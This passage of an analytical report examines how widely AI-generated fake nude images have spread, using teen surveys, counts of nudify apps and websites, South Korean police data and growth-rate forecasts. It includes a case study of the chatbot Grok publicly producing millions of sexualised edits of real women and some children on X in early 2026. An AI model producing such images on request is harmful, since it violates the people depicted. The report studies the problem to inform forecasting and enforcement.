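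Cronin's evidence is of limited use for forecasting. Both main examples are weapons that spread, so they cannot show how many equally cheap and simple products did not spread. The features are also a better guide to how easily people can obtain a technology than to how many will ever misuse it. Industry bought dynamite in huge quantities, but very few people ever planted a bomb with it.

### Misuse that never came

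All five cases are in the table because someone counted instances of the misuse. People start counting after a misuse has become large enough to cost money or make news, so there are no data series for technologies whose feared misuse never happened.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose experts fear 100 new technologies, and 20 of them come to be widely misused. Half of those 20 leave a usable data series, but only 2 of the other 80 do. A researcher who collects all 12 series will find widespread misuse in 10 of them and would conclude that feared misuse becomes common 83% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

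Criminals have little to exploit in a technology that few people buy. In November 1998, phone security specialists met in Florida, and Gregson recorded their predictions, including that thieves would put stolen identity cards into the new satellite phones and call from anywhere in the world. An article on the meeting called this a potential "gold mine". Iridium, the best-known satellite network, filed for bankruptcy the following August after attracting only a small fraction of the customers it had planned for.

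Another speaker expected criminals to start cloning SIM cards, the chips that identify a customer on digital networks, some time after 2000. Researchers had already done so in a laboratory, but no wave of cloning comparable to the one in the 1990s followed. Operators could replace the weak cards, and thieves had easier methods. Criminals did later find ways to trick phone companies into moving a victim's number to a new card.

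Speakers at the same meeting also gave a third warning, correctly, that identity fraud would grow as sales moved to the internet, where nobody sees the customer's face. A reference class built only from warnings that came true would include online identity fraud but leave out satellite phones and SIM cloning. A better class would start from lists like the meeting's, made before anybody knew the outcome, and track every warning on them, including those that came to nothing.

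## What surveys show about use and attitudes

Several research teams have asked teenagers whether they make sexual images with AI, and the published figures range from 2% to 55%. A forecaster needs one of these figures as a starting point. It would also help to know whether attitudes change before behaviour does, because people are more willing to report their opinions than their offences.

### Three surveys of American teenagers

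*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) found that 55.3% of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 had made at least one image with a nudify tool. Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families about media, surveyed 1,314 teenagers of the same ages for *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) and found that 8% had made AI sexual content of any kind and 44% had seen some. Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, asked more narrowly whether people had used technology to make a fake nude of someone else. In both its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 2% said they had.

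| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What counted | Had made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | January 2025 | 557, aged 13–17 | Naked images made with a nudify tool, including of oneself | 55.3% |
| Common Sense Media | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,314, aged 13–17 | Any AI sexual content, including of oneself or fictional characters | 8% |
| Thorn | Sept–Oct 2024 | 1,200, aged 13–20 | Fake nudes of someone else | 2% |
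| Thorn | Nov–Dec 2025 | 657, aged 13–17 | Fake nudes of someone else | 2% |

Much of the gap depends on whom the images show. The 55% in *Prevalence of Generative AI Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents*, a summary by Steel's own university, George Mason, are teenagers who used the tools "on themselves". American law still treats such a picture of a minor as criminal material, but someone who makes one out of curiosity and doesn't share it has harmed nobody else, so the 55% doesn't measure uptake of harmful use. Common Sense Media's 8% also includes many uses that harm no real person, such as making pictures of cartoon characters.

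The two surveys from late 2025 show how much the wording matters. Burson ran both, the fieldwork overlapped, and both used opt-in panels of people who had volunteered to take surveys. Yet Common Sense Media's survey gave 8% and Thorn's gave 2%. Among teenagers who had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had, 51% told Common Sense Media that it showed fictional characters, and 36% that it showed friends, peers or other people they knew. If 36% of the makers had pictured people they knew, the 8% would shrink to about 3%, which is close to Thorn's figure.

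Estimates of how many teenagers make AI sexual content can differ even within one survey. When Common Sense Media asked the 586 teenagers who had seen such content how they came across it, 3%, or about 18 people, ticked "I made it myself". Elsewhere in the questionnaire, about 105 said they had made some. Teenagers who make a picture may not think of this as coming across it. A forecaster would start from about 1% using the first answer, but 8% using the second.

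### Why Steel's figure is so high

Pictures of oneself cannot explain all of Steel's results, because 36.3% of the teenagers also said that somebody had made an AI nude of them without their consent. Thorn found 6% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. Among Common Sense Media's respondents who had seen AI sexual content, 11% had seen some that showed themselves, which is about 5% of the whole sample. Steel's figure is about seven times higher than these three.

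Recruitment may explain part of this. Qualtrics, a survey company, showed Steel's consent form to 9,098 parents, who could read the questions in advance, and 967 agreed. Families comfortable with a questionnaire about nude images probably differ from the rest. In the extreme case that no teenager in the other families had ever made such an image, the rate across all the families would be about 6%. Steel and Common Sense Media both call their samples nationally representative, but that refers to the mix of ages, races and regions. Quotas and weights correct that mix, but not differences in attitudes between people who agree to such a survey and people who don't.

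It is also unclear who answered Steel's survey. Of the 936 people who went on to it as teenagers, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17, even though their parents had just consented on behalf of a child in that range. Steel removed them, but if they were the wrong people or were clicking without reading, some of those who remained may have been too.

Careless clicking especially inflates estimates from this kind of question. Steel offered five answers, from never to regularly, and four of them count as use, so a person who clicks at random has an 80% chance of being counted as a user. But if the true rate were 8%, about two-thirds of the sample would have had to click at random to produce 55%. Steel's attention and speed checks make that very unlikely.

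Part of the result could be real. Steel cites a pooled estimate that 14.8% of young people had created or sent ordinary nude pictures of themselves, and a fake might seem safer to experiment with. Most of the use Steel found was also occasional.

### How honestly people answer

Fear of getting into trouble leads some respondents to underreport harmful use. Making a fake nude of a classmate is a crime in the United States, and teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey answered on a device their parent had handed them. In Steel's survey, 20% of respondents had a parent present, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

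False admissions can offset denials. If half the makers deny it, the true rate behind Thorn's 2% is 4% when no non-makers falsely say yes, about 2% when 1% of them do, and zero when 2% of them do.

People report others' behavior more readily than their own, so questions about friends offer a check on self-reports. Thorn found in 2024 that 12% of young people knew someone who, while under 18, had made or passed on fake nudes of minors. If 2% of teenagers were makers and each respondent knew what ten peers had done, about 18% would know a maker, so the two figures are compatible. Common Sense Media's figures are less consistent. If 8% of teenagers made AI sexual content, 57% of respondents should know a maker under the same assumption, but only 13% did. Either most makers keep quiet about it, or they cluster in a few groups of friends, or the 8% is too high.

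### Adults and other countries

*Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) reports on a mid-2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults. In the survey, 1.8% admitted to some form of offending with fake sexual images, and 2.2% said they had been victims. Respondents in every country considered the practice harmful.

Such numbers can lose their definitions when others repeat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the 2.2% as the share of people who had a fake intimate image made of them, but Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, put that share at 1.2%. The 2.2% presumably also includes people whose images somebody shared or threatened to share.

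An older survey found a rate about nine times higher. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a 2022 finding by Flynn and colleagues that 11.3% of respondents had been the subject of a "deepfake" or digitally altered sexual image made without consent. That survey also counted photographs edited by hand, a practice much older than AI image tools. Umbach and colleagues list other reasons why such surveys disagree. Some questions are about images being "posted" and others about images being "shared", and the terms "nude", "intimate" and "sexually explicit" cover different pictures. Many surveys also recruit only university students.

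*Behind the Deepfake* surveyed over 2,000 British adults and found that 8% had made a deepfake, meaning any convincing AI fake of a person, including jokes. *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (Renzella et al., 2026) also counted fakes in general, and found that 10.1% of boys and 4.0% of girls at Australian school workshops had made one. Common Sense Media's shares are almost identical, at 11% of boys and 4% of girls, but its question was about sexual content.

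*AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) provides the first national figures for Australia. According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary by an Australian member of parliament, the researchers surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual abuse involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. If each respondent was in effect answering for five people, the rate per person would be about 0.8%. Victims may not tell their friends, so the true rate could be much higher.

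### Which figure to start from

The best starting point for forecasting fake nudes of real people is Thorn's finding that 2% of American teenagers had ever made one by late 2025. Of the three American figures, only this one comes from a question that matches the harm. A reasonable range is 1% to 4%, which allows for sampling error and for makers who deny it. Common Sense Media's 8% suits a different forecast, such as how many teenagers will ask an AI product for sexual pictures of any kind. Steel's 55% may indicate how normal the tools have become in some families, but it is not a good estimate of the share of teenagers who abuse others.

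Two percent is 20 people in a school of 1,000 pupils, and more than 400,000 of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17. These are people who had done it at least once, and none of the surveys shows how many do it regularly.

Uptake may have grown even though Thorn found 2% in both years. The first survey included adults up to the age of 20, and the second figure comes from about 13 teenagers. Even with matching age groups, Thorn would need about 3,800 respondents in each survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. Thirteen people are also too few to show who the makers are. In 2025, Thorn found a higher share of makers among girls (3%) than boys (1%), while Common Sense Media found more boys than girls.

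### Do attitudes move first?

If opinion reliably shifted before behaviour, a forecaster could watch opinion and worry less about these errors. The longest test comes from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey of American school pupils that has run every year since 1975. Pupils fill in the questionnaire at school, so the sample does not depend on which parents join an online panel. They answer questions about drug use, whether they disapprove of it, and how much they think people would harm themselves by using a drug, which is called perceived risk. The table gives approximate figures for marijuana among pupils in their last year of school.

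| Year | See great risk in regular use | Used in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 35% | 50% |
| 1991 | 79% | 24% |
| 1997 | 58% | 39% |
| 2006 | 58% | 32% |
| 2011 | 46% | 36% |
| 2019 | 30% | 36% |

Up to 1997 the two columns move in opposite directions, as expected if attitudes affect use. In the early 1990s, perceived risk began to fall about a year before use began to rise. Bachman, Johnston and O'Malley (1998), in *Explaining Recent Increases in Students' Marijuana Use*, found that the falls in perceived risk and disapproval could explain the rise. Truancy, evenings out and weak religious commitment predicted which pupils used marijuana in any given year, but could not explain why overall use rose.

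That result is consistent with attitudes influencing behaviour, but pupils reported both in the same questionnaire. Some pupils may have started smoking first and then decided it was harmless.

*The Social Norms of Birth Cohorts and Adolescent Marijuana Use in the United States* (Keyes et al., 2011) tested whether pupils' marijuana use depends on the opinions of others their age as well as their own. It used the answers of 986,003 pupils between 1976 and 2007 to calculate what share of each birth cohort (people born in the same year) disapproved of marijuana. In cohorts where fewer than half disapproved, the odds that a pupil used it were 3.5 times higher than in cohorts where nearly nine in ten did. For example, if 20% of pupils in the disapproving cohort used marijuana, about 47% would in the tolerant one. The analysis held each pupil's own attitude constant, so even pupils who disapproved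 were more likely to use marijuana if they grew up in a tolerant cohort.

The relationship between perceived risk and marijuana use broke down after 2006. Between 1991 and 1997, perceived risk fell by 21 points and use rose by 15. At the same ratio, the 28-point fall in perceived risk between 2006 and 2019 would have brought use to about 52%. Use reached 36%, and almost all of the small increase came before 2011. Miech, Johnston and O'Malley argued in 2017 that a decline in cigarette smoking had hidden the effect of falling perceived risk, because teenagers who do not smoke are much less likely to try marijuana. If so, attitudes still mattered, but a forecaster would have had to predict smoking as well.

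Thorn has a shorter record of a behavior closer to making fake nudes, which is teenagers sharing nudes of themselves. In 2019, 39% of American teenagers thought it normal for people their age to share them with each other, and by 2024 that had fallen to 26%. The share who had sent one was 15% in both years, then dropped to 11% in 2025. Attitudes seem to have changed before behavior, as a leading indicator would, but the 2025 drop probably reflects a change in the sample or in the filtering of careless answers more than a change in teenagers. Nearly every sexual experience that Thorn tracks became rarer that year, and the share of minors who had ever passed on someone else's nude without consent fell from 10% to 3%. A lifetime total can fall only as older teenagers leave the age range, and only about a ninth of this group leaves each year.

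### Applying this to fake nudes

Thorn found in 2024 that 84% of young people thought fake nudes harmed the person shown, while the other 16% said they did not cause harm or that it depended. Only 2% had made one, so use could rise to 16% without anyone changing their mind about the harm.

Perceived risk in the marijuana surveys is also a different belief, mostly about harm to the user, who has a selfish reason to care about it. The harm of a fake nude falls on somebody else, and some people who make one want to cause that harm. One 14-year-old boy told Thorn that he had made his "to get revenge on them for bullying me". A closer equivalent of perceived risk would be how likely teenagers think it is that a school or the police would catch them. Thorn did ask whether it is legal for a minor to make a fake nude of someone else, and 19% thought it was.

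A single reading of 84% cannot show a trend either. Monitoring the Future can show a shift in attitudes because its researchers have repeated the same questions for decades. Use can also grow while most people disapprove of it. In 1997, about four in five pupils in their last year of school still disapproved of regular marijuana use, although past-year use had risen from 22% to 39% over the previous five years.

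### Why people do what most condemn

Teenagers may overestimate how many of their peers use AI to make nudes of other children, but Thorn's 2023 figures don't show whether they do. That year, 11% of minors told Thorn they believed friends or classmates had done this, and Thorn points out that this is well above the 2% who admit it. But a pupil can correctly report that a classmate has done it even if very few pupils have. If 2% of pupils have done it, about 45% of classes of 30 will contain at least one of them, so the 11% could be correct. To measure overestimation, researchers would have to ask how many pupils in 100 had done it and compare the answers with self-reports from the same schools.

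The evidence for pluralistic ignorance in general is better. *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) found that Princeton students believed others were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. Nobody has yet shown the same for fake nudes.

Disapproval has less effect on what people do in private. Of the 24 people in Thorn's 2024 survey who had made AI sexual images, 27% had never shown them to anyone. Brigham, Wei and colleagues, in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans about hypothetical AI fakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed others making such images and opposed sharing even more, but some found it more acceptable for people to seek the images out. Someone who condemns sharing may therefore feel free to look at these images, and perhaps to make them in private. Common Sense Media found that 23% of those who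 had seen AI sexual content thought it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

A national average can also hide small groups with their own norms. Makers in Thorn's survey mentioned pressure from friends among their reasons, and 30% had shown the pictures to people at their school. Suppose that one teenager in 20 belongs to a circle of friends who find such pictures funny, and that 40% of the people in those circles have made one. Overall uptake would then be 2%, even if everyone outside the circles condemned such pictures and never made one. The cohort averages that Keyes and colleagues used would not show such circles.

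Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 82% told Common Sense Media that making it without permission should be illegal. Girls were more likely than boys to agree strongly (72% compared with 57%). How strongly teenagers agree may be a better guide to who is likely to take part than the overall percentage.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) found something similar for ordinary uses of AI. In British surveys from 2023 and 2024, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly, and the gap was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on society. Respondents were judging AI in general, not an abusive use of it. Each survey also questioned different people, so the data cannot show whether anyone's worry came before a change in use.

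## Measuring the spread of tools that make fake sexual images

Surveys of teenagers cover too few years to show how quickly the making of fake nudes has grown, but counts of the tools and their products go back to 2018. Researchers have counted videos, website visitors, downloads, images and police cases. None of these totals directly measures how many people have started using the tools.

### From celebrity videos to one photograph

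In late 2017 a Reddit user with the name "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Making one took a powerful computer, many pictures of the face, and skill. Few people could do it, and most of their targets were female celebrities (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone*). Deeptrace, an Amsterdam security company, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, up from 7,964 seven months earlier, and 96% of them were pornographic. Reddit had banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, and a website called MrDeepfakes became the main meeting place. At its peak in 2023 it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person, according to a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

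The number of photographs needed to make a fake fell first. In 2019 a program could turn a single picture of a clothed woman into a fake nude, so one snapshot of a neighbour was enough. Its maker withdrew it within days, but soon an automated account on the messaging app Telegram did the same for anyone who sent it a picture. By the end of July 2020, Deeptrace (by then renamed Sensity) had found publicly shared fakes of about 105,000 women, 27 times as many people as MrDeepfakes showed at its peak.

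From 2022, people with some technical skill could download small add-ons that taught open-weight image generators to draw one particular person. Cui and colleagues note that about 20 photographs were enough to make a new add-on. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted nearly 35,000 such add-ons in 2025, with almost 15 million downloads in total, although some people who downloaded them will have made non-sexual pictures.

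Commercial websites removed the need for skill, since the customer only has to upload a photograph, click and pay. The network analysis firm Graphika estimated that 34 such sites had 24 million visitors in September 2023. In 2025 the publication Indicator estimated that 85 sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Some visitors only look, and nobody outside the companies knows how many upload a picture.

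The targets changed too. Cui and colleagues collected posts from a section of 4chan, an anonymous message board, for 41 days in early 2026. They identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos, and 55.8% of these showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The comparison exaggerates the change because the earlier research studied MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrity targets. The software that sorted the pictures also correctly sorted only 88 of 100 test images. But people requesting pictures, who have a particular person in mind, asked for ordinary people nearly three times as often as celebrities.

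The 4chan data also show why counting producers understates demand. A small group answers the requests, and its busiest member posted 780 items in six weeks. Someone who wants a fake picture of a colleague doesn't need the tools or skill to make one if a stranger is willing to do it.

### Billions of downloads

By 2026 the tools were in mainstream app stores, where people could find, install and pay for them in a minute or two. In January the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, reported in *Broken Promises* that it had found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph.

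For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (October 2026), researchers set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two for each company's app store, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. They searched for 14 phrases, installed the first 15 apps that came up for each phrase, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. The accounts had access to 135 apps that could undress the woman or put her in a sexual video. Parental controls did not block these apps, mainly because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

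The analytics firm AppMagic estimates that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue between them. That is nearly one download for every adult in the world, so it cannot be a count of abusers. Many of the apps are photo editors and video generators with ordinary uses. The total includes downloads by people who installed one for those uses, people who installed one before it could make fake nudes, and people who installed several. The download figures don't show what share led to a fake nude of a real person. If one download in 1,000 did, there would be 5.5 million such cases, and if one in 100 did, there would be 55 million.

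Comparing the project's three totals for 2026 is no better.

| Report | Apps that could undress people | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | 38 | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The search method explains much of the jump. For its April report, *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched for seven phrases, nearly all of them explicit, and tested the top ten results. In October it used twice as many phrases, more than half of them general terms for editing pictures or making videos, and looked further down the list. General terms bring up mass-market apps with enormous numbers of users.

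A November 2026 investigation by the magazine WIRED and AI Forensics, a European non-profit, identified more than 400 connected apps and web addresses (Patel, 2026, *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*). The apps posed as pet-portrait makers, language courses and fitness programs, but hid generators of sexual and violent fakes. The researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*).

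In September, 27 of these apps in Google's store had a total of about 350,000 downloads, an average of 13,000 each, compared with 41 million for the apps in the October report. Apps made for abuse seem to be downloaded far less than general apps that happen to allow it. The hidden features did not appear for everyone who installed the apps, so the 350,000 downloads are not an exact count of the people who could use those features.

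Advertising is another possible measure. An audit by Indicator found at least 4,431 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms since 4 December 2025. Some led to services that did not deliver the promised pictures, which suggests that some of the advertisers were ordinary scammers. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect demand, but they don't measure actual demand.

### Grok and the first days of 2026

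All these tools required the user to take several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four: getting a tool, finding a photograph of the target, generating the fake in private, and posting it somewhere else. xAI combined these into one step when it connected its chatbot Grok's image editing to the social network X. A user could reply to a woman's own photograph with a short request, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture underneath.

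The practice grew over about two weeks. DW reported many complaints after an "edit image" button appeared in late December 2025. According to the firm Copyleaks, quoted in Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'*, adult performers began the trend by requesting sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising, and other users then requested similar pictures of women who had not agreed. The Quint traced the first recent successful request it could find to 17 December and found hundreds by 30 December. On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

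Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. Over the next nine days, starting with the post, it published more than 4.4 million, or about 490,000 a day. Several teams then tried to work out how many of them were sexual.

| Period | What counted | Share of images | Sexual images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Dec – 1 Jan | People in minimal clothing | 53% | |
| 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% | 161,000 |
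| 31 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 200,000 |
| 29 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 273,000 |

Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* bases the 53% on 20,000 images that AI Forensics collected. The researcher Genevieve Oh made the 24-hour count, which Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) first reported. Conger and colleagues got the total number of posts from an analytics company. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The highest daily figure is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded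 X with millions of sexualized images*.

The shares differ mainly because the studies used different definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so women in minimal clothing made up about 43% of all images, almost the same as the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. The center also counted men and children, and classed any picture of someone in swimwear as sexualised. Its widely quoted figure of 23,000 images of children is based on 101 pictures in its sample, and sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

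Oh's count is harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 sexual images an hour were 85% of Grok's output, the total was about 190,000 images a day, well under half the average Conger and colleagues report. Either Oh picked a quiet day, or one of the methods missed or overcounted many posts. A forecaster should probably treat any daily figure for that week as uncertain by a factor of two.

Oh found that the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Grok produced 85 times as many if 79 is the combined figure for the five sites, or 17 times as many if it is the average for each site. The comparison covers only published images. Private use of nudify websites could be much larger, but none of these researchers could see it.

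### What happened after the restrictions

On 8 and 9 January X limited Grok's public image tool to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users, who pay for their accounts, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, output would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues confirm that output fell significantly but give no figure. On 15 January X announced that Grok would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By then the share of images showing people in minimal clothing was already under 10%.

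After the restrictions, Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits for a time, and its separate app and website continued to make sexual pictures in private. None of the counts above captured users after they moved to the app or website.

Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexualised pictures of real people on X between 19 February and 27 March. They sampled about two million public conversations with Grok and kept the 50,041 in which it had produced an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reader confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. That is 3.05% of image conversations, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, peaked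 once at slightly above 6%, and did not fade.

The 53% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall from one to the other. Bouchaud counted anyone in minimal clothing, whoever had asked for the picture, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. The drop from 53% to under 10% in January is better evidence of a decline, since AI Forensics made both measurements.

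The same study comes closer than any other to measuring uptake. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and nine of them accounted for 20%. The sample included only a fraction of each person's requests, so the true share who had ever done it was probably higher than 4.2%, and some apparent one-time users were probably regulars. It also covered only people who had chosen to make images with Grok, by then mostly subscribers, so the 4.2% is a poor guide to the public at large.

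### Easier tools or visible examples

The surge may have happened because the button and the one-step process made such pictures easier to create, or because users saw strangers, and then the platform's owner, making them openly.

The timing favours visible examples over ease of use as the explanation for the spread. Grok was already posting pictures in answer to requests to undress women in May 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*, and no comparable wave followed. The new button removed some effort in late December, but the volume grew from hundreds of requests to hundreds of thousands of images a day only after Musk's post, and the tool does not seem to have changed that day. Ynetnews also reported an account from Copyleaks in which the requests about other women were similar to those that performers had first made about themselves.

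But an example of this kind also makes the tool easier to use, because someone who reads a successful request learns that the tool works and what to type, as well as that other people do it. The holidays, press coverage and a gradual release of the button could each have added to the jump. Restrictions ended the wave by raising the cost and blocking requests, although millions of examples were still on the site.

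Most likely, easy tools made a wave possible and visible examples determined when it came. In the Bass model, a post by someone with Musk's audience acts like an advertisement and counts toward p, while any requests copied from other users count toward q. Forecasters could have seen months in advance that the tools were easy to use, but they could hardly have predicted the date of the post.

X also had a weak incentive to act early. Its head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the pictures. Unlike the carriers that paid for cloned calls, a social network may gain visitors from abuse until regulators or advertisers object.

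### Police cases in South Korea

South Korea has the longest official series on sexual deepfakes. Its National Police Agency recorded 156 cases in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Police identified 682 suspects in 2024, of whom 548 (80%) were teenagers.

The jump in South Korean cases in 2024 reflects both more offending and more reporting. In August the public learned of Telegram groups in which students shared fake nudes of classmates and teachers, sorted by school. Police began a special operation, and in September parliament made it a crime to possess or watch such material. Police recorded 297 cases in the first seven months of 2024, about 42 a month, and 905 in the last five, about 181 a month. The later rate reflects publicity and police effort as much as any change in offending. But the earlier rate was already almost three times the 15 a month of 2023, and because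 that rise came before the scandal, it is more likely to reflect a real increase in offending.

Police counted 1,553 cases in the twelve months to October 2025, an increase of less than a third from 2024. After the earlier sharp rise, the number of cases was much higher but growing more slowly.

### Six growth rates from the same history

The simplest forecasting method assumes that a quantity grows by the same factor every year. If a count goes from A to B over t years, the yearly factor is

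(B/A)^(1/t).

The next table applies this formula to the counts above. The last column shows what Thorn's late-2025 figure of 2% of American teenagers would become after one year under each factor.

| Series | Change | Yearly factor | 2% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to nudify websites, 2023–25 | 24 million to 18.5 million a month | 0.85 | 1.7% |
| South Korean cases, 2021–23 | 156 to 180 | 1.07 | 2.1% |
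| Deepfake videos online, 2019–23 | 6.5-fold | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| Deepfake videos online, 2018–19 | 7,964 to 14,678 in seven months | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| South Korean cases, 2023–24 | 180 to 1,202 | 6.7 | 13% |
| App downloads, January–October 2026 | 705 million to 5.5 billion | 15.5 | 31% |

Forecasts of the share of teenagers who have made a fake nude range from a slight fall to nearly a third. The lowest is impossible for a fixed group of people, because the 2% counts everyone who has ever made one, and that number cannot fall. Neither the lowest nor the highest forecast deserves much weight, because the lists of websites and apps behind each series changed between the two measurements. The 6.5-fold rise is a 2023 estimate by a private company, which AI Forensics cites as an increase of 550%.

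For two of the series, we can compare forecasts based on past growth with what happened next. In 2019, extending the growth of the previous seven months would have predicted nearly a million deepfake videos by 2023, but the later count implies about 95,000. In South Korea, extending the growth of 2021–23 would have predicted about 193 cases in 2024, a sixth of the actual number. Switching to the latest growth rate at that point would have predicted about 8,000 cases in 2025, roughly five times the actual number.

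The Grok episode shows the same problem on a scale of days. Output rose 14-fold in nine days, doubling about every two and a half days. At that rate, Grok would have been producing nearly 100 million images a day after another 18 days.

If a forecast has to use one of these rates, the one from the four-year series of videos is the least bad. It averages over early enthusiasm, covers a period of large technical improvement, and gives about 3% for late 2026. But the series counts videos instead of people, and it includes old videos along with new ones.

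### What enforcement has done so far

Restrictions by the company that controlled the tool had the quickest effect. X imposed them within about two weeks of Musk's post, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and authorities in France, Britain and California had opened investigations. Output fell immediately, though some abuse continued in public and more may have moved into private use.

App stores and advertising platforms have so far responded with repeated removals. After the April report, Apple took down 15 of the apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, but in October the researchers found 135. Apps already installed on the test phones kept working after the stores removed them. Apple tightened its rules in October. Meta sued the maker of one app in June 2025 over more than 87,000 advertisements,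 according to The Next Web (2026). In the November investigation, it acted against 11,600 advertising accounts, but similar advertisements were still appearing as WIRED finished its work. Chad Steel, who ran the George Mason University survey, said in Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) that many teenagers already know how to reach such services without an app store or an advertisement.

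Reporting by victims has worked badly on X. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers reported sexual images posted without consent, and X removed none of them in three weeks. When the researchers filed copyright complaints instead, X removed the images quickly.

American law has had little measurable effect on the forums. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The House passed it just before MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) treats the two events as one shock and estimates its effect on three other websites. It uses a synthetic control, which combines unaffected data series to estimate how each site would have developed without the shock, and compares that estimate with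 what happened. New posts, contributors and requests did not drop. Some users may still have been deterred, because people who lost MrDeepfakes may have moved to these sites and replaced others who left.

Forum users pay attention to the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a conversation from August 2025 in which one user reasoned that British law still left fakes of celebrities legal. The paper recommends stricter rules for payment processors, model-hosting websites and file-sharing services, which the whole trade depends on. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that American attorneys general have already written to payment processors and search engines, and cites 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes. This kind of pressure is more like the technical defences against phone cloning than like arrests, because it works through companies that offenders cannot easily avoid.

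European regulators have moved more slowly than X did. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and was still issuing updates on it in October. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or better enforcement of the ones it has.

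Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned nudify apps, along with AI systems for making sexual images of children, through an amendment to its AI Act. The ban is too recent to have produced any data. Researchers could test its effect by comparing visits to nudify websites, and downloads of apps that exist only for this purpose, in EU countries and elsewhere before and after that date. The effect on general photo editors would be harder to measure, because a seller can remove the nudify feature and keep nearly all its downloads. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded will keep working despite the ban.

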